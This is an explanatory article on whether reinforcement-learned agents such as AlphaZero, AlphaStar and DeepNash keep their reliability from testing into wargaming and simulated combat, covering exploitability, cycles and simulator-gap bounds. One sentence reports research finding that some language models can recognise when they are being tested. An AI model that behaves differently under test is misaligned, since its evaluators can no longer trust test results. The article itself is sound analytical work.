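# Do reinforcement-learned agents behave in use as they did under test? Reliability in wargaming and simulated combat

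## How game-playing agents are trained, and what wargames use them for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and learns to favour actions that score well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, chess, poker and video games among the fields where programs trained this way have surpassed human expertise.

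Armed forces use wargames, in which people take charge of the sides in an imagined conflict, make decisions and see the consequences. Defence ministries draw on the results when they plan future forces, choose equipment or prepare for operations. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned a study of whether the methods behind the Go programs could make wargames quicker, cheaper or better, and whether they might reveal new tactics for existing equipment. In the resulting report, *AI and Wargaming*, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) saw real prospects but noted that the famous results came from abstract games such as chess or commercial ones such as StarCraft II, neither of which is directly relevant to real wargames. How well a program's record of wins predicts its performance outside the game depends on what the program learns and from what experience.

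### States, actions and rewards

The learning program is called an *agent*. At each step it receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. In Go, the state is the position on the board, an action is placing a stone, and the reward comes only at the end, for a win or a loss. The agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes is its *policy*. Today this is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters.

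Training adjusts the parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is this expected sum from that state onwards. In Go, it is roughly the chance of winning from the current position.

Go players see the whole board, so Go is a game of *perfect information*. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so they must act on an incomplete observation of the state, as commanders nearly always must.

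In that definition, "expected" means averaged over the situations that come up in training. A policy can therefore score close to the maximum and still have learned nothing about a situation that training never produced.

### AlphaZero's training loop

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a very pure example of the method because it starts with no human games to copy. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and a network with random parameters (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

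The network takes in a board position s and outputs a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a number v. The probabilities are a first guess at a good move. The number v estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

A tree search then improves on the network's guess. *Search* means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulated lines of play from the current position for each move. At each step, the search favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to positions with high estimated values, and that it has not yet visited often. By the end, the moves that did best in the simulations have the most visits. Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a second list, π, which is usually better than the network's first list.

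AlphaZero plays both sides of the game like this, picking its moves in proportion to π. Some random noise in the search makes it try moves that it would otherwise neglect. At the end, the rules give the result z. Every position in the game now comes with two training targets, the search's probabilities π and the actual result z, and the training algorithm nudges the parameters θ so as to reduce the quantity

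l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when its initial move probabilities differed from those the search produced. The third, weighted by a constant c, penalizes extreme parameter values. The adjusted network then plays the next games. A better network improves the search, which in turn produces better training targets, so the agent can improve from random play without a teacher. This is called *self-play*, in which an agent learns from games against itself or its earlier versions.

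AlphaZero's training for chess ran through 44 million games in about nine hours on some 5,000 specialised processors. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in the version published in *Science* in December 2018) reports that the trained program then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

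AlphaZero learns from whatever positions arise when it plays itself, and the mix can be lopsided. In shogi, Silver and colleagues found that it often played one of the two most common human openings but hardly ever the other, because it left that line on the first move. To test whether its strength was narrow, they started extra chess matches from the openings most popular among humans, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every one. This test was somewhat easy, because AlphaZero had found the common human openings for itself and played them frequently in training. It also won convincingly from the starting positions of the 2016 computer championship, which were chosen independently of its self-play.

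AlphaZero's search also depends on knowing the rules perfectly. To look ahead, the program must compute exactly which position follows each move, whether the game is over and who has won. With that information, search can correct some of the network's mistakes. Silver and colleagues point out that it averages the network's estimates over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel. But averaging doesn't reduce the error if the network misjudges all the positions below a move in the same way.

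### Wargames, simulations and exercises

Some military writers use the word "wargame" only when people make the decisions. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a guide for practitioners from NATO Allied Command Transformation that is not official NATO doctrine, defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in a setting where failure is safe and "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". If an automated system makes the decisions, the activity counts as computer- or simulation-assisted analysis.

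A *combat simulation* is software that computes the movement, detection and losses of forces, with or without human players. It can run alone or serve as the adjudicator in a wargame, which determines the results of the players' decisions. A *live exercise* puts real people and equipment in the field. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, exercise participants mostly have to show that they can follow their training, plans and procedures, while wargame players are free to try something else.

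So an agent that fights itself a million times in a combat simulation is not wargaming in this sense. The NATO handbook lists as limitations that wargames cannot be reproduced exactly and do not predict outcomes, because they depend on what particular people decide. Analysts can repeat automated runs at will, but a million repetitions only show very precisely what happens in the simulation. Analysts need separate evidence to draw conclusions about a war from those results.

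Professional wargames are also much larger than board games. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone. Goodman and colleagues compare this with *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations*, a commercial wargame detailed enough to help adjudicate professional ones. A player in that game may direct hundreds of units, has more than ten billion possible combinations of orders, and makes around 100,000 decisions in a game. On most of their criteria, StarCraft II and Dota 2 (video games of real-time command and team combat) resemble wargames more than chess and Go do. They add that all the most impressive results needed a very large number of simulated games. An armed force that wants an agent of this kind therefore needs a fast simulator that a program can copy and restart from any point.

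### Opponent, planner, pilot

An agent can command the opposing force in a wargame. An active adversary is the most familiar source of difficulty in a military wargame, and finding staff to play one takes time and money. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the agents in combat simulations and commercial games as mostly rule-based, and deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, as a fairly recent arrival. An agent in this role must do more than play well. Organisers often restrain the opposing force so that the game serves its purpose, and an agent that wins by means no real adversary would consider may spoil the game.

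Another use is to generate *courses of action*, the candidate plans that a military staff compares before choosing one. An agent plays through a scenario many times, and the staff study the plans it produces. This suits two of the kinds of wargame that Goodman and colleagues list: games that replay a single plan to examine its turning points, and games that look for sensible tactics for proposed equipment, such as a new rifle or an autonomous vehicle. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a NATO conference paper, describes training agents for decision support in many parallel copies of a simulation to save time. Armed forces are still at an early stage with such tools. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the centre held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment only in November 2025.

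An agent can also control a platform, such as an aircraft or a ground vehicle. It then chooses continuous quantities, such as angles and forces, many times a second. MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move robot limbs, is the least similar to wargames of the research environments that Goodman and colleagues compare, and they advise caution in applying results from it to wargames. The same caution applies in the other direction, because an agent's good record at planning a campaign is poor evidence that it can fly an aircraft.

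### Does the policy transfer, or the method?

AlphaZero is evidence that a training method can generalise across games, though people often cite it as proof that the trained systems do. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network architecture, with nearly the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game from random parameters. The chess network could not have played Go at all, because it reads an 8 × 8 board and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network reads a 19 × 19 board and chooses among 362.

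*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, rightly concludes from this that AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong, and that the three games are similar enough for one kind of program to play them all. That conclusion is about what developers can build. Showing that a trained policy keeps its strength when its setting changes would require testing that policy, unaltered, in the new setting.

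The two claims also have different practical consequences. If only the method transfers, every new scenario may require a new training run, which produces a policy that nobody has tested. Goodman and colleagues estimate that a single AlphaZero training run costs $250,000 or more, and that the StarCraft II work cost several million dollars, including the development team. The method also has conditions, which were met in the board games where it worked: the rules are exact, a simulated game takes moments, and everyone agrees on who won. A computer-moderated wargame meets some of these conditions, but war meets none of them.

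In some intermediate experiments, the developers start with the old parameters and train them further in the new setting. Success there shows that the old parameters were a useful starting point, but not that the old policy would have performed well without further training.

### What changes between test and use

An agent is *under test* when it acts in conditions the tester chose, and *in use* when it acts for its purpose in conditions the tester did not choose. A public match against a champion is therefore still a test if the developers agreed on the rules, map and time limits beforehand.

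In both cases the agent normally runs on a *frozen policy*, one that no longer learns. A frozen game policy behaves differently in use because its inputs differ, not because it is concealing its behaviour, as a language model that recognises a test might. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that some language models can recognise tests. A difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets is called *distribution shift*. For agents in wargames and simulated combat, it has three sources.

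An agent may face different opponents in use than it did under test. Self-play teaches it to handle the positions that its own style of play produces, but a human or another program may steer the game into other positions. A win rate depends on the opponents it was measured against, so it can be high even when the policy's exploitability, the most that a best-possible opponent could gain against it, is also high.

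The scenario may change, with a different map, other forces, a new objective or fewer supplies. Chess has one standard starting position, and even the championship openings are played under the same rules. Military scenarios vary far more, and planners use wargames largely because the next conflict will not repeat the last one.

The real world may also behave differently from the simulator. This *simulator gap* does not exist in Go, because the program's rules are the rules of the game. A combat simulation relies on assumptions about how far a radar sees, how often a missile hits and how fast a column moves on a wet road. If an assumption is wrong, an agent's best tactics may depend on that error, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator.

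How much each of these matters depends on the agent's job. An artificial opponent can play in the same simulator that trained it, so the gap between simulator and reality does not weaken its play, though it does affect any lesson that analysts apply to a real conflict. When an agent is used to plan a course of action, the plan has to work against a real enemy on real terrain, so all three can change at once. For an agent that flies an aircraft, the gap matters from the first real flight, even without an opponent.

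## What theory guarantees and what it leaves open

Of the things that can change between test and use, theory offers a guarantee only for the opponent. In *two-player zero-sum* games, where one side's gain always equals the other side's loss, there is a policy that no opponent can beat on average, however strong or strange that opponent is. An agent with such a policy would not need a new test for each new opponent. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, and a wargame with two sides and a single agreed score can be one too.

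### A policy that no opponent can beat on average

Write the payoffs to the first player as a table A, with a row for each option that player has and a column for each option of the opponent. Both may also choose at random. If the first player picks rows with probabilities x and the second picks columns with probabilities y, the first player's average payoff is xᵀAy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

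max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v

On the left, the first player commits to x and the opponent makes the most harmful reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. Both orders give the same number v, which is the *value* of the game. A pair of policies that achieves it is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

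Moon (2026) explains in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in a zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. An agent therefore never has to guess which equilibrium policy its opponent has adopted.

Theory guarantees a minimum average payoff but leaves much of an agent's behaviour open. In one of Moon's examples, the first player chooses between two rows and the opponent chooses among three columns. The first column pays the first player 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, the second column pays 0 and 1, and the third pays 1/4 in either row. The value of this game is 1/4, and the first player secures it by choosing the first row with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Two agents at opposite ends of that range are both optimal, but against an opponent who always chooses the first column, one averages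 1/4 a game and the other 3/4.

The guaranteed minimum result can also be low. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed the value of several games with hidden moves. In one, a nine-cell version of the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces, the value is 1 for the player who moves first. A perfect policy in the second seat therefore loses every game to a perfect opponent. An equilibrium policy is guaranteed not to lose on average only if the game is even or the agent plays both seats equally often. Military scenarios are rarely even, and an agent that plans for the weaker side cannot switch sides.

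### Exploitability, and why a win rate can hide it

An opponent's *best response* to a fixed policy is the reply that earns the opponent most. The *exploitability* of the policy is the best response's payoff minus the value of the game to that opponent. In the notation above it is

v − (min over y of xᵀAy)

and it is zero exactly when x is an equilibrium policy.

Rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, is symmetric, so its value is 0. An agent that plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30% earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 a game against an opponent who always plays scissors, but 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 against one who always plays paper. A tester who had only the scissors player would record an average gain, and more games would make that estimate more precise without showing the loss against paper.

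| Opponent | Agent: 40/30/30 | Agent: equal thirds | Agent: always rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | +0.1 | 0 | +1 |
| Exploitability | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The test against scissors ranks the three agents in exactly the wrong order for exploitability. It gives the best score to the agent that always plays rock, which is as exploitable as an agent can be, and the worst to the equilibrium policy, which breaks even on average, even against weak opponents. Developers can also make an agent more exploitable by switching off its randomness before use, so that it always takes its most probable action. The 40/30/30 policy then becomes the always-rock policy, and its exploitability rises from 0.1 to 1.

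Exploitability is a better measure of reliability than a win rate, but it is hard to compute for large games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes it exactly, in under two minutes, for five games with up to about 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to act. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of roughly 10¹⁷² possible states for Go, which is too many for an exact calculation. Testers can instead train an opponent against the frozen policy and measure how much it wins, but this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

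Rudolph and colleagues also observe that in complex games, agents with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably. But reliable wins don't imply low exploitability, as the always-rock agent shows.

### Cycles

An agent that learns from games against its current self is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that mostly plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. It beats its previous version at every stage, so a chart of its progress would show steady improvement. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some learning methods cannot represent a random choice, which leaves them maximally exploitable in this game. Methods that adjust the probabilities directly can represent one, but in general their play cycles, diverges or becomes chaotic.

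A game is *transitive* if A beating B and B beating C always means that A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*. The usual rating scales do not capture this difference. The Elo system, used in chess, predicts the result of a match from the gap between the two players' ratings (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*), and a game that followed its formula exactly would be purely transitive. If one agent always played rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, all three would get the same rating. Elo would then predict even matches between them, although the same agent always wins in each pairing.

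Games people care about can, at least in principle, contain very long cycles of policies, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. In the paper's construction, each player spends the opening placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them is to win, and play to produce that result. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle.

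Czarnecki and colleagues argued that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are a feature of weak play. They hypothesized that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows to a point at the strongest policies. If this is right, strong agents can mostly be ranked on a single scale, and an agent that beats other strong agents should beat nearly everyone.

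They tested the idea on nine games, several of them in small versions such as Go on a 3 × 3 board. For most of these, they generated about 1,000 agents per game, including some that tried to lose, by varying how far ahead a search program looked. They then measured how large the cycling groups were at each skill level. The real games had the predicted shape. Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in more than a billion online chess games between people, and found that non-transitivity peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most of the players were, and declined above that. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

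This is good evidence about the policies that search programs and human players use, but much weaker evidence about opponents built to defeat one particular agent, because the samples included hardly any. Later experiments tested the hypothesis with such opponents. Wang and colleagues trained some that beat the superhuman Go program KataGo but lost to most amateurs.

The hypothesis also has exceptions that should interest military users. In one, the game Blotto, two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and the larger force takes each field. Czarnecki and colleagues found that as play in Blotto improves, the number of policies a player has to mix keeps growing. They set Blotto aside because theorists devised it for study, whereas their claim concerns games that people enjoy. That restriction is fair for a theory of games, but war is not a contest of skill designed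 for enjoyment, and a large part of it is dividing forces under uncertainty.

### Fictitious play, leagues and regularised methods

Researchers have known since the 1950s how to stop the cycling in principle. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951, two players meet repeatedly, and each makes the best reply to the mix of moves the other has played so far. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these mixes approach the set of equilibria in every zero-sum game.

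The mix of moves played so far approaches equilibrium, but the moves themselves keep cycling. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a rock-paper-scissors case in which the players cycle through the three moves in ever longer runs, with each run three rounds longer than the previous run of the same move. Robinson's theorem therefore covers the average of all the policies so far, but not the latest policy, which is the one a developer would naturally save. To use the average, a developer can, for instance, draw one of the policies at random before each game and play it to the end.

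It also does not guarantee that the approach is quick. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the remaining gap (the total that both players could still gain by switching to best replies) shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds. At that rate, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten moves per player in which the rate is only t^(−1/3), so the same improvement takes 1,000 times as many. Abernethy and colleagues then showed that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, by building a family of games in which the rate is t^(−1/k) for any whole number k from 2 upwards. With 76 moves per player the rate is t^(−1/8), and a tenfold improvement takes 100 million times as many rounds. These games were built for the purpose, and nobody has shown that wargames resemble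 them. Still, a buyer cannot tell from a guarantee of convergence alone how far a given training run has got.

Even the mix may never settle. Moon proved that in games like the two-row example above, where a range of mixes is optimal, fictitious play approaches that range but cannot converge to any single mix in it. If the developers froze the policy a week later, they could therefore get one that is about as safe but acts differently.

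In a large game, fictitious play has to use a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in place of the exact best reply that Robinson's proof assumes. Each round then takes a full training run and produces only an approximate best reply.

A *league* is a population of agents that serve as training opponents for new ones. DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program AlphaStar in a league that included "exploiters", agents whose task was to find weaknesses in the others. The best-understood version of league training is *double oracle*. Each round, the algorithm computes an equilibrium among the existing members, trains a best response to it and adds that agent to the league. With exact best responses, exploitability eventually falls to zero. Before then, the equilibrium mixture is safe against members of the league, but opponents outside the league may beat it easily. *Global Policy-Space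 Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the central difficulty as using limited computation to build a small population that represents the full game well.

In the experiments of Czarnecki and colleagues, training with a small population cycled, but in almost all the real games it reached the strongest policy once the population passed a critical size. They concede that there is no simple way to find this size without searching the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game outright.

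*Regularised* methods try to make the latest policy safe, so that nobody needs an average or a league. They add a penalty for straying from a reference policy. In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), each update picks the policy π that maximises

(expected value of π) − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t)

where KL measures how far apart two policies are, ρ is the reference policy, π_t is the current policy, and α and η are constants. The second term damps the cycling by pulling the policy towards ρ, and the last keeps each step small. The price is that, for a fixed α, the policy that comes out is an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. To reach an equilibrium of the original game, the developers must shrink the penalty or move the reference policy during training.

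The remaining exploitability can be considerable. *GARIP* (2026) reports exact figures for two toy versions of poker at default settings. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, exploitability was 0.54 for MMD and 0.30 for R-NaD, the regularised method behind DeepMind's Stratego program. In the larger Leduc poker, it was 0.55 for MMD and 0.23 for R-NaD. The method that *GARIP* proposes was less exploitable, at 0.076 in Kuhn and 0.074 in Leduc, but this advantage did not hold when each method used its best settings.

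The largest comparison so far also centred on tuning. Rudolph and colleagues ran seven algorithms on five games, trying 50 settings for each combination and then doing fresh runs of the five best, for 7,000 runs in all. The three general-purpose methods (MMD and two standard algorithms with no special provision for games) did at least as well as those derived from fictitious play, double oracle and a third family with similar guarantees. They also mostly outperformed R-NaD. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are rather alike, that they tried only one representative of each family, and that every run stopped at 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. Still, algorithms with stronger theoretical guarantees often produced more exploitable policies, so an armed force that wants to know how exploitable an agent is will have to measure it.

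### Positions that self-play seldom reaches

An equilibrium policy has to play well enough after every move the opponent might make, including moves that self-play seldom produces, such as those in a shogi opening that AlphaZero hardly ever played. After these rare moves, a neural network still outputs an action by extrapolating from positions it has seen.

Such a weakness can survive both training and testing if it rarely comes up. Suppose an agent always loses from a certain kind of position, which occurs once in 10,000 games of self-play. Repairing the fault would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the training signal for repairing it is very weak. A match of 1,000 games against a similar opponent has a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never reaching the position. But an opponent that can force the position wins every game. The agent's measured strength and its exploitability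 are then both close to their maximum.

Search helps if it looks far enough ahead to see the loss coming, but otherwise it inherits the network's error.

### How simulator errors add up

The discussion so far has covered agents that train in the same game they later play. There is also a bound for agents that train in a combat simulation but are then used for real decisions.

Let the same policy run in the simulator and in the world. Suppose that, from the same situation and after the same action, the chances of what happens next differ between the two by at most d in *total variation*, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Now imagine the two runs side by side, with their random draws linked so that they agree as often as possible. As long as the runs have been identical, the policy observes the same thing in both and acts alike, and the next step keeps them identical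 with probability at least 1 − d. After H steps they are still identical with probability at least (1 − d)^H. Identical runs have the same winner, so the probability of winning can differ by at most

1 − (1 − d)^H

For d = 0.001 and H = 200, this is about 0.18. An agent that wins 70% of its simulated battles might therefore win anywhere from 52% to 88% of real ones, even though no step of the simulation was off by more than 0.1 percentage points.

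Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the underlying result in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. It replaces an older bound that grew without limit as the number of steps rose. They also give an example that reaches the new bound, in which a rewarding state lasts forever in one model but has a small chance at every step of turning into a worthless one in the other. So nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the errors.

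It is a worst case. In a real simulator, errors in opposite directions often offset each other, and a crude model can predict the winner quite well. But the figure of 0.18 is not very reassuring, for three reasons.

The first is length. If each of the roughly 100,000 decisions in a game of *Command* counts as a step, d must be about one in two million to keep the bound below 0.05.

Then d has to hold in every situation that could arise, and the opponent's behaviour is part of "what happens next". If the real enemy does something the simulated enemy never did, d can jump to 1 at that step, and the bound then gives no guarantee.

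Finally, nobody can verify a d of 0.001 for most of what matters in combat. Estimating a missile's hit probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence would take almost a million firings if the true value is near one half.

### Why optimisation makes it worse

The bound covers every policy, including one trained in the simulator. Training affects how close the policy is likely to fall to the bad end of the range.

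Lobel and Parr show how much an agent can lose by optimising in an inaccurate model. The simulator may undervalue the policy that is actually best and overvalue the one that training selects. Each error can be as large as the bound, so the selected policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the bound. In the example above, that maximum shortfall is 0.36, enough to make a side that would probably have won more likely to lose.

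The overvaluing is systematic. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans would each win exactly half the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each plan's chances by a random amount, typically 5 percentage points either way. The plan that scores best will then show a win rate of about 66%. Running it another million times in the same simulator will still give about 66%. If the staff had picked a plan at random, the simulator's estimate would typically have been off by only 5 points.

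Reinforcement learning goes further than picking from a list, since it changes the policy step by step towards whatever scores well. Suppose a simulator's radar model loses low-flying aircraft behind one ridge a little too easily. Human players who rarely fly there will hardly notice, and the simulator may still closely match records of ordinary exercises. An agent rewarded for survival can end up behind that ridge in every game. The error to check is therefore the error in the states that the trained policy visits, rather than the average over ordinary play, and nobody knows which states those are until training is over.

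### Where war departs from a two-player zero-sum game

All the guarantees about opponents require a game between two players with exactly opposed interests. Adversaries in a war usually share at least an interest in avoiding an escalation that ruins both. When players share interests, an equilibrium may be a poor outcome for everyone. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, as given in Zhang and colleagues' survey of self-play, the prisoners serve seven years each if both confess and two years each if both lie. But each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess.

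A hypothetical crisis between two states illustrates a different problem. Each side can back down or stand firm. Each cell of this table lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Opponent backs down | Opponent stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent backs down | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Agent stands firm | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

There are two equilibria in which one side stands firm and the other backs down, and each side prefers the one in which it stands firm. If both play the policy from their preferred equilibrium, they collide and get −10 each. The equilibria are no longer interchangeable, which is what made them safe in zero-sum games, so an agent has to guess which one its opponent will play.

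Suppose next that the developers make this crisis zero-sum by rewarding the agent for its payoff minus the opponent's. Mutual ruin now scores 0, the same as mutual restraint, and standing firm scores 2 points more than backing down, whatever the opponent does. Flawless training would produce an agent that always stands firm. Its exploitability would be exactly zero, and test games scored in the same way would not show anything wrong with it, however many were played.

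The training methods also lose their guarantees. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) recounts a two-player game, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1963, in which fictitious play never converges. Each player has three moves, and the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

The guarantee no longer holds with three players, even when the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three toss fair coins, nobody can gain by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and everyone averages 0. If two of them secretly agree to show the same side every time, the third is the odd one out in half the games and loses 1 a game on average, despite still playing an equilibrium policy. Coalitions are common in war, but the standard measurement of exploitability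 does not account for them. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent for Liar's Poker, a three-player bluffing game, and estimates its exploitability by training one opponent against two copies of the agent with a fixed policy. The opponent had more trouble as the agent's training went on, which is encouraging, but the test did not include two opponents cooperating against the agent.

People can disagree about the payoffs, such as how many aircraft a bridge or a week's delay is worth. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time has zero exploitability. If a win with rock over scissors counts double, the same policy loses on average a third of a point per game to an opponent who always plays rock. A commander who weighs losses differently from the developers has changed the game in the same way, so the exploitability calculated with the developers' payoffs no longer applies.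 The adversary's payoffs are even harder to determine, because the adversary has reasons to misrepresent them.

The table A also contains only the options that somebody thought to include. Moon built the example with two rows and three columns by adding a column to a smaller game in which the first player could guarantee 1/2. That one new option for the opponent cut the guarantee to 1/4, and no policy, however well trained, can guarantee more. In war, the new option might be a weapon, an ally or a way to jam navigation signals that did not exist when the agent was trained.

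## Matches against humans, from Go to war games with hidden information

Nobody can compute exploitability for a game anywhere near the size of a wargame, so most of the evidence about strong agents comes from matches against people. A win shows that a training method handled the features of one game, and some games resemble wargames far more than others. In 2020 Goodman and colleagues rated six kinds of research environment on how closely they resembled a professional wargame across fourteen features. The list, which they called a work in progress, is now partly out of date because researchers have since overcome several of the obstacles on it.

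### What separates Go from a wargame

The table compares Go and the commercial wargame *Command* with two games that agents have mastered since 2020: Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and Generals.io, an online strategy game.

| | Go | Stratego | Generals.io | *Command* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the player | Nothing | Ranks of enemy pieces | Cells not next to the player's own | Whatever the sensors miss |
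| Timing of moves | In turn | In turn | Simultaneous | Simultaneous |
| Units ordered at once | One | One | One | Up to hundreds |
| Typical length | About 200 moves | Over 380 moves | About 730 turns in self-play | About 100,000 decisions |
| Chance in combat | None | None | None | Yes |

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are closer to wargames than Go is, but Goodman and colleagues found that simple Atari-style video games are a better model of wargames in how a game is won and how much the scenario varies. An agent can therefore master StarCraft II without encountering the variety of scenarios and objectives that wargame planners expect.

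Goodman and colleagues estimate that a StarCraft II player has about 100 million options at any moment if each option is a mouse click, and more than ten billion if each is a set of orders to units. They prefer unit orders as a model for wargames, where an agent doesn't need to learn to use a mouse. Developers can reduce the number of options by having the agent choose from scripts written by experts, such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar". This can speed up learning by orders of magnitude, but the agent can then find only plans that the scripts allow, which is a drawback if it is meant to discover new tactics.

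Goodman and colleagues left the need for a fast, copyable simulator off their list because it isn't strictly part of a game, but the teams behind the Stratego and Generals.io agents each built one.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league with two kinds of exploiters. Some trained against the main agents, and others trained to find weaknesses in the whole league. According to Protothema's *DeepMind’s AI agents conquer human pros at StarCraft II* (2019), the agents won ten games in a row against professionals in an early exhibition, and the humans won one.

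A later version of AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's public ladder, a ranking system that repeatedly pairs players of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that it reached the top league and ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. It used anonymous accounts, so opponents treated it like any other player. This makes the rating fair, but it also gave opponents little chance to prepare for AlphaStar or to try the same trick on it twice.

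In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight each other, and each player controls one hero, which can have up to 80,000 possible actions at a time. OpenAI's agents, OpenAI Five, learned without data from human games. According to Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, they played against both current and earlier versions of themselves, with hand-designed rewards for progress during a game as well as for winning.

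OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019, under rules that allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days. Berner and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of those 7,257 games, which were played against 3,193 teams.

The 42 losses are more informative than the 99.4% win rate. Only 29 teams inflicted them, so some teams won more than once. If the losses had fallen on teams at random, hardly any team would have won twice. Some of the repeat winners were probably just very good, or played many games. But the same pattern would also appear if a few teams had found a tactic that worked and reused it, and the win rate would not show this.

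### Stratego and the problem of hidden pieces

Stratego players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a 10 × 10 board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players show their ranks, and normally the lower-ranked piece comes off the board. Capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). The average game lasts more than 380 moves, compared with about 40 in chess, according to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*.

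In Go, the right move is the one that leads to the best position. In Stratego, a move's value depends on which pieces the opponent probably has, and a player can judge that only by considering how the opponent would have moved other pieces. It also depends on the player's own habits, because someone who advances boldly only with strong pieces soon reveals which pieces are strong. The best poker programs handled this by converting the game into a different form, but Sokota and colleagues explain that this becomes more demanding as the amount of hidden information grows.

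Google DeepMind (2022) concluded that search would not scale to Stratego and built DeepNash without it. DeepNash trained with R-NaD, a regularised method that penalises departures from a reference policy. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains that each time play settled into a stable policy, that policy became the new reference.

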